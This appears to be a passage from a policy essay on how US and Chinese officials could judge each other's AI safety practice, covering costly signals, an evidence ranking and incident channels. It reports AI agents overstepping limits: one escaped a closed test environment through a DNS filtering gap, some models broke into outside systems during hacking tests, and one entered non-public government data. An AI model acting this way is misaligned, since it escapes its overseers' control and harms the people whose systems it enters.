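This result concerns information about how capable the rival is, not how careful it is, so it isn't a reason to avoid studying a rival's safety practice. It does suggest that officials should be careful about announcing that the race is very close, because people who believe this have more reason to cut corners.

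The model assumes that precautions always slow development and that one winner takes everything, which is much of what is in dispute. It shows how dangerous a race would be under those conditions, but it can't show that the United States and China are in such a race.

### The dispute over slowing down

The argument about China became much more prominent on 12 September 2026, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable group of agents could do far more damage than the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

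He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed with him.

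Trump did not. The next day he said that America was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He accepted that there could be some guardrails, but blamed the warnings on "negative forces". On 14 September he said that the only guardrail AI needed was "a strong and smart president" (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed*).

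House Speaker Mike Johnson also wanted "some guardrails", but not if they weakened America's edge over China. Two days later he ruled out a moratorium for the same reason and said that AI companies could regulate themselves (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). Bessent also wanted to stay ahead, but he was less willing to let the companies regulate themselves. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) quotes him as telling them, "We cannot absolve you of responsibility".

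In these remarks the three men talked about losing the lead, not about how Chinese companies test their models. Their argument was close to the one Thompson describes. It could be right even if every Chinese developer were careful, so better evidence about Chinese safety practice might not have changed their minds.

Asked about Amodei's essay, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run Global Times went further in *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), saying its investigation had found an "ulterior motive", which was to keep control of the market. It noted that the essay appeared the day after Anthropic's plans for an enormous share sale became public, and that Anthropic was still spending heavily on computing power. Zhang Xiaorong, a Chinese analyst it interviewed, said the leading companies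 wanted to turn a temporary advantage into lasting barriers for everyone else.

Other experts told Qi, who writes for the same newspaper, that the call to slow down and the refusal were both meant to contain China. This is a clear example of the bad-faith model, since nothing an American does about the pace of AI could count as evidence against their view.

Still, the Chinese critics had some good evidence. Amodei's essay also called for tighter controls on chip exports and for action against distillation. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, relays a Reuters report that Amodei wanted democracies to slow down only as far as they could without losing their lead. A Chinese official could believe that Amodei was sincerely afraid of AI and still see a plan to keep China in second place. Salib (2026), an American law professor, argues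 in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a deal that keeps it there permanently.

One of the critics, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, also told Qi that "no company will actually slow down", but Anthropic later postponed a training run and OpenAI paused some training, both for safety reasons. The companies may also have had commercial reasons, such as avoiding another embarrassing break-in. Even so, an assessor in Beijing who had agreed with Ma should now think it more likely that American companies will accept some delay for safety.

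Global Times articles are better evidence of what Beijing wants foreigners to hear than of what Chinese officials believe. Scott Singer says in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) that China's response probably reflected its rivalry with America and might not last. He thinks Beijing could change its position as Chinese companies see more signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

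The two governments were also more cooperative than their public remarks suggested. When Xi visited Washington later in September, they agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. In October, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reported on the American plans for the channel. In November, Bessent said that the two sides would exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. Neither he nor China promised to slow down, but both governments evidently thought they could discuss testing without giving up the race.

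### Refusing to pause alone is different from skipping tests

A courier company might be unable to stop deliveries for a month without losing its customers to a competitor. That is no reason to stop checking the brakes on its vans. The checks take a few minutes and protect its own drivers even if the competitor never checks anything.

AI developers are in a similar position. A developer that pauses for a long time gives up all the progress it would have made, and much of the benefit depends on other developers pausing too. It gives up much less by running a safety test, and much of the benefit goes to its own country. If an American model would help a terrorist make a weapon, or would break into its own developer's systems, Americans are better off if somebody finds out before release, however careless DeepSeek is.

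Many people accept the argument against a unilateral pause but don't accept shortcuts. Bauschard agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues. Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He still wants laws that require risk assessments, testing, audits and outside evaluators inside companies, along with limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Anthropic had already dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, but it still tests its models and publishes results.

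Politicians often blur the distinction. Murphy (2026) reports in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* that Johnson said "China will overlap us" if the government began to regulate AI. This claim is much stronger than his objection to a moratorium, because a regulation might require only a week of tests. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, came closer to defending shortcuts openly when he ordered the armed forces to adopt more AI. He said that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted by Arbel and Tokson).

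Testing and pausing are not fully distinct, because a test makes little difference unless a bad result can delay the release, and a long enough delay amounts to a pause. A government that fears losing might therefore want its companies to accept more risk before they hold a model back. That could be reasonable in an emergency, but it only affects where to set the threshold for delay, and the test would still be needed. Hegseth, too, would need to know how badly aligned a system was to judge whether speed was worth the risk.

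A rival's carelessness can be a reason to do more safety work. If Chinese companies release models that help criminals break into computers, American companies need to know which attacks those models make possible and how to stop them. The same is true for Chinese companies if the careless developer is American.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Soviet officials, for example, broke the rules on biological weapons while believing that the United States was doing the same. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, and then secretly expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes that pretended to do civilian research.

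Many people in the Soviet programme thought that Nixon's announcement was a trick and that the Americans had hidden their weapons work, according to Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), which draws on interviews with former Soviet scientists. At least some were sincere. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he believed this until he visited American sites in December 1991 and found no sign of a weapons programme.

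The Americans had helped create this suspicion. Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe deception operations in which double agents passed Moscow false information about American chemical and biological weapons. Russia has kept the most important archives closed, so it remains uncertain how much the false information influenced Soviet leaders.

The belief can't have been the original cause of the programme, because Soviet work on biological weapons began in the late 1920s, more than a decade before the Americans started theirs. The expansion of the 1970s also had strong supporters with other motives. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering could produce new kinds of weapons, and the armed forces wanted them too. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West, and a secret military programme was a good way to fund it.

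Belief in an American programme probably mattered more as a justification than as a motive. Scientists could think of their work as defending the country, and officials had an answer for anyone who asked why the Soviet Union was breaking a treaty it had just signed. If the belief had been the main motive, Soviet leaders should have been eager to find out whether it was true. They could have proposed mutual inspections, but those would have exposed their own programme.

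Even if the Americans had kept a secret programme, the Soviet response would have been hard to defend. The Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and vaccines would have protected its people better than more anthrax. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 Soviet citizens, and the authorities blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

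The United States faced the same choice with better evidence. By 1980 its government openly, and correctly, suspected that the Soviet Union was violating the treaty. It did not restart its own biological weapons programme, but continued to work on defences such as vaccines, which were useful whether or not the Soviet Union was cheating.

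## What evidence could change a hostile assessor's mind

When Nixon announced that America was giving up biological weapons, many people in the Soviet programme didn't believe him. A president who meant to keep the weapons could have said the same thing. Similarly, careful and careless AI developers can both easily say that they test their models, so this assurance shouldn't persuade an assessor who already suspects the worst.

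### What makes a signal costly

A costly signal is an act that a careless actor would find too expensive or risky to imitate. The political scientist James Fearon described two ways for a government to send one in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). It can sink costs by paying up front, as when it moves an army to a border, or tie its hands, as when it makes a public threat that will embarrass it if it backs down. An AI company sinks costs when it hires a large testing team, and ties its hands when it signs a contract that penalises it for releasing a model that failed an outside test.

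Fearon wrote about governments that want rivals to believe their threats, while Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) is about governments that want rivals to believe they are peaceful. Two states may both prefer to cooperate, but each fears that the other would take advantage. Kydd argued that a well-meaning state can reassure its rival by taking a risk that is large enough to deter an aggressive state but small enough for a nervous, well-meaning one to accept.

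In December 1988 Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut his forces by 500,000 men and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A government planning to invade West Germany would have needed those tanks. Khrushchev's 1956 cut was larger, but American officials found it easier to explain as a way to save money.

The same reasoning works for AI companies. Suppose a government offers a contract worth $20 million in profit to any company that lets outsiders test its next model and delays the release if the model fails, which would cost the company $50 million. A careful company has already fixed most problems, so it expects a 10% chance of failing. Its average cost is $5 million, less than the profit, so it accepts the contract. A careless company has a 60% chance of failing and an average cost of $30 million, so it refuses.

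The example depends on the size of the reward. If the contract were worth $40 million, the careless company would accept too, and an assessor would learn nothing from its acceptance. If a delay cost $250 million, even the careful company would refuse. A flat fee of $10 million would also fail, because both companies would pay it to get the $20 million. A signal therefore works best when it costs a careless company more than a careful one, and expense alone isn't enough.

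*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applied these ideas to AI. It added costs that a company pays in instalments, such as continuing to let outsiders verify its systems, and costs that it can partly recover, such as research into how models work. One of its examples was Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until after ChatGPT's release, to avoid speeding up the race. The delay was expensive, but it couldn't reassure outsiders until Anthropic explained the reason months later.

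### Ranking the evidence

The table puts six kinds of evidence in order, starting with the kind that should move a hostile assessor most.

| Evidence | How hard it is to fake | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Joint tests by both governments | Very hard, because the rival's experts help to run them | The model's behaviour and each side's testing methods |
| Outside testing before release | Hard, if the testers choose the tests and can publish | The dangers of one model, while there is still time to act |
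| Reported incidents | Hard, if the victims can confirm them | Failures inside the company, including with unreleased models |
| A delayed or cancelled release, with reasons | Fairly easy, because products are often late anyway | Whether a bad result can change a decision |
| A published bad result | Fairly easy, if the result also advertises the model | That somebody ran a test |
| A binding law with penalties | Easy to pass and then ignore | Very little until a regulator enforces it |

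The details can change this order. A law that sent inspectors into laboratories would rank near the top, and an outside test would rank lower if the company could suppress the report.

The United States and China have not announced a joint test of an AI model, but rivals have tested more sensitive technology together. In 1988 American scientists measured a nuclear explosion at the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk, and Soviet scientists measured one in Nevada. Each side could check the other's methods for estimating the size of a blast, which helped both countries in 1990 to ratify a treaty limiting such tests.

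Governments including the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. China isn't a member. The network has run joint tests of AI. In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and studied how small differences in method affected the results. A later round covered ten languages, including Mandarin. The early exercises used models that anyone could download, so no company had to reveal secrets.

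Washington and Beijing could start by each running an agreed set of tests on a DeepSeek model and one of OpenAI's open-weight models, then comparing the results. This wouldn't expose either country's strongest models, but each side would learn whether the other knows how to test for the gravest dangers and reports what it finds. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 couldn't provide this evidence because no Chinese institute took part.

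Tencent included outside evaluations of Hy4's frontier risks in an 81-page system card. According to Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, it was the first major Chinese AI company to do so. A bad result just before release could have embarrassed Tencent.

How much an outside test proves depends on what the testers can see. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception, but nobody yet knows how to carry out such an audit. So the best outside tests in either country still leave a determined sceptic some room for doubt.

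**Reported incidents.** A company would rarely invent a story about losing control of its own model. Anthropic searched more than 141,000 test runs for break-ins like the ones its models had committed during hacking tests. Two of the affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. Anthropic could probably have kept quiet, so its report is good evidence of candour.

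OpenAI reported that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during internal training and evaluation in June 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that OpenAI found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. If a Chinese developer disclosed a similar failure with an unreleased model, the disclosure would be among the best evidence Washington could get without an inspection.

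**Delayed releases.** In late September 2026 OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", said Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks and that OpenAI was worried about unauthorised behaviour. A sceptic could see the delay as political theatre, since it was announced a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. But OpenAI gave a reason specific enough to test, and its explanation would look much weaker if outside testers found as much unauthorised behaviour in the next version.

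Thorbecke reports that two Chinese companies have also limited what they release. Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship closed. Moonshot's decision is better evidence of caution, because making a model less capable could lose it sales and outsiders can measure what it removed. Alibaba may have kept its best model closed because selling access makes more money than giving away the weights.

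**Bad results.** In August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra's hacking ability had reached "Critical", the highest level in its *Preparedness Framework*. Such a result can also advertise a model, but this one triggered expensive obligations. The framework already required safeguards during the development of a Critical model, even if OpenAI never meant to release it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI then slowed Astra's development, as the framework required. A careless company could have avoided these obligations by reporting a lower level.

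The shutdown results in the V4 Pro assessment DeepSeek commissioned did little to advertise the model, so they are more persuasive than another boast about hacking would be.

**Laws.** The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is tiny for a company that spends billions on training, but the law still has some effect on what companies disclose. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses Californian and European rules, covers some models used only inside the company, where they might evade human oversight.

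Chinese officials have announced plans for a law covering the full life cycle of AI, according to Thorbecke. Chinese regulators already make companies test for forbidden political content, so they know how to impose testing. If the new law required tests for help with weapons and for loss of control, it would be much better evidence than another voluntary framework, and a first penalty under the law would be stronger evidence still.

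### How Beijing might read OpenAI's halt

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. 北京商报 traces the pause to an AI agent that contacted an outside chatbot from inside a closed test environment. The agent was looking up information and could not reach a search engine directly, so it got out through a gap it found in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later.

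OpenAI blocked the gap in two places but, instead of restarting the training run, planned a new one with more work on alignment. The halt was the company's second in three months, and Beaumont quotes its promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services continued as normal.

A suspicious official in Beijing could explain the training halt in several ways without crediting OpenAI with much care. OpenAI was short of computing power. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that earlier in September it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan to preserve capacity. Chips that aren't training a new model can serve paying customers, so OpenAI may have given up less by halting than it seemed. The official could test this explanation by checking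 whether OpenAI reopened subscriptions while training was stopped.

OpenAI may also have wanted to look responsible while politicians were discussing new rules. Sam Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a pause with other companies, and Chinese critics might see that as an attempt to slow everybody else down. But OpenAI stopped its own work without waiting for its competitors, giving DeepSeek and Anthropic eleven days to gain on it.

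The decision not to restart the run is harder to explain as a publicity move. A company that only wanted to look good could have fixed the gap, waited a few days and resumed the run. Abandoning it meant losing some of the computing time already used, though outsiders don't know how much.

Suppose the Beijing official starts out as suspicious as the assessor in the earlier example, with a 5% chance that test results govern OpenAI's releases, 15% that they rarely matter and 80% that the company barely tests. The official guesses that such a halt would have a probability of 50%, 20% and 5% under the three hypotheses. Seeing the halt changes the estimates to about 26%, 32% and 42%. The official still has serious doubts about OpenAI, but should no longer feel sure that it barely tests.

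These guesses assume that the halt happened as OpenAI described it, and Beijing can't inspect the data centres. A false account would be risky, since many employees would know the truth and some had already resigned over safety. The official can also look for safety measures that require continuing extra work. Under OpenAI's new controls, staff must halt a flagged process unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes the extra work as a "substantial safety overhead". If OpenAI keeps doing this work after the publicity fades, that will be better evidence than the halt alone.

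北京商报 reported the halt without suggesting that it was a trick, and treated the escape as a warning about a real danger. This shows that Chinese readers can get a fair account of an American safety decision, though one newspaper article can't show what Chinese officials think.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

The White House announced the AI dialogue and the incident channel on 25 September, but the two governments used different names for the same agreement. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

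The agreement is weak evidence about safety practice, because a careless government would also be glad to receive warnings about its rival's accidents. The channel could produce much better evidence if either government used it to report a serious failure in one of its own country's models, because the admission would be embarrassing and the other side could often check whether it was true.

By mid-November the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after an alert. EconoTimes cites a warning by Christopher LaRoche in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side might mistake a technical accident for an attack. Calls may also go unanswered. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

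Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before they face an emergency. Routine messages about minor incidents would help to build that habit and give each side a record to judge the other by. A government that had reported 20 small failures would be more believable when it denied responsibility for a large one.

Bessent spoke of the planned exchange of testing practices on 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), but China's public summary of the dialogue didn't mention testing. Beijing may not have agreed to the topic, or it may simply publish shorter summaries.

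Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts Trump's warning that regulation could hold back innovation with Xi's call for human control. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military action (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither country can easily check whether the other keeps humans involved, because an attack looks much the same whether or not a person approved it.

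Trump also told reporters that the two countries needed some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and Thorbecke notes that China's official account covered AI safety in a single line. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips. Chinese officials could reasonably see this as hostile, but it is little evidence of whether American companies test their models. What is public so far about the Shenzhen meeting should barely change either side's estimate of the other's safety practice.

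### Why good evidence may still fail

A detailed report on how a model broke into a computer system may help criminals do the same, so openness can be dangerous for the side that practises it. In *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du point out that reporting a failure helps everyone, while the company that reports it suffers the consequences. They argue that Washington could still cooperate on narrow matters, such as containing AI-enabled cyber incidents, without trusting China or sharing its own best models.

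Brundage and colleagues suggest limiting leaks from an audit by letting a few members of the audit team read sensitive material at the company's offices, under a strict confidentiality agreement. An American company might not admit Chinese officials even on those terms, but it might accept an auditor from a country that both governments trust.

Cryptography could help show when a company tested its model. The company can use a standard formula to turn its private test report into a short code, and publish only the code on the day it releases the model. Changing a single word of the report would change the code. If the company later shows the report to an inspector, the inspector can recompute the code and confirm that the report existed by release day. The method can't show that the report is true, but it could settle whether results published six weeks after a launch came from tests done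 before it.

A company might also behave well only when watched. From 2009 to 2015 Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during those tests. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. An AI company could likewise give testers a safer model than the one it sells, or run its full safety process for only one well-publicised release. Outsiders can detect the first by repeating some tests on the public version, but to detect the second they need to follow several releases, including minor ones that the company doesn't advertise.

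Tests of public models can't rule out a hidden one. A developer could have its commercial model tested thoroughly while training a stronger one for its own use or for the army. Auditors might find signs of this in records of how the company used its chips, because a large training run uses a great deal of computing power. An assessor who can't see those records should estimate the risk of hidden models separately, rather than dismiss every good test of a public model because a secret one might exist. That objection applies equally to every developer in both countries.

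Some people also benefit from remaining unconvinced. The belief that China is careless helps an American executive argue for lighter regulation, and it helps an official argue for tighter chip controls. In China, the belief that America is careless or scheming helps to justify spending on home-grown technology. When Washington sought talks on AI, Chinese state media and commentators said it was afraid of losing the race, according to Asia Times (2026). This is another example of the bad-faith model, because they treated an offer to talk as a sign of weakness.

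More evidence may never persuade hostile assessors, but a government can make their disbelief harder to defend by recording in advance what its sceptics say would change their minds. If an official says in January that only outside testing before release would count, then dismisses such testing in June, they will have to explain the change to colleagues. The evidence may also persuade others who matter, such as legislators, allied governments and the rival's own engineers.

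### What to watch until December 2027

The list below dates from 5 December 2026. The assessor is estimating the chance that a country's leading developers test seriously and act on the results, whether or not their government pressures them to. If a good outcome is unlikely even for a careful country, the absence of one should lower the estimate only slightly.

| When | Country | Raises the estimate | Lowers the estimate |
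|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 2026, when Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami | Both | They publish rules on which incidents to report and name the offices responsible | One side withdraws from the channel (another vague statement should change nothing) |
| January 2027, when Anthropic is due to begin its postponed training run | United States | Anthropic describes the safety work it finished during the delay | The run begins with no account of what the delay achieved |
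| From January 2027, when New York's RAISE Act takes effect | United States | A regulator investigates or fines a developer | A developer openly breaks the law and nothing happens |
| DeepSeek's next major release | China | The model card has test results that outsiders can reproduce | The card is missing, or old jailbreaks still work |
| The next flagship models from Tencent, Alibaba and Moonshot | China | Tencent repeats its outside testing before release and another company copies it | Tencent drops the practice without explanation |
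| OpenAI's next model at the Critical level | United States | OpenAI publishes the result and slows down again | It weakens the framework shortly before a release |
| By July 2027 | China | A draft AI law requires tests for weapons and loss of control, with penalties | The draft covers only content and ordinary security |
| By July 2027 | United States | The government's testing centre publishes results on American models as well as Chinese ones | It publishes only results that embarrass Chinese companies |
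| By September 2027, a year after the agreement on the channel | Both | One government reports an incident that the other had not discovered | Outsiders uncover a serious incident that a government knew about and hid |
| By December 2027 | Both | The two governments publish a joint test of at least one model from each country | One side agrees to a joint test and then blocks the results |
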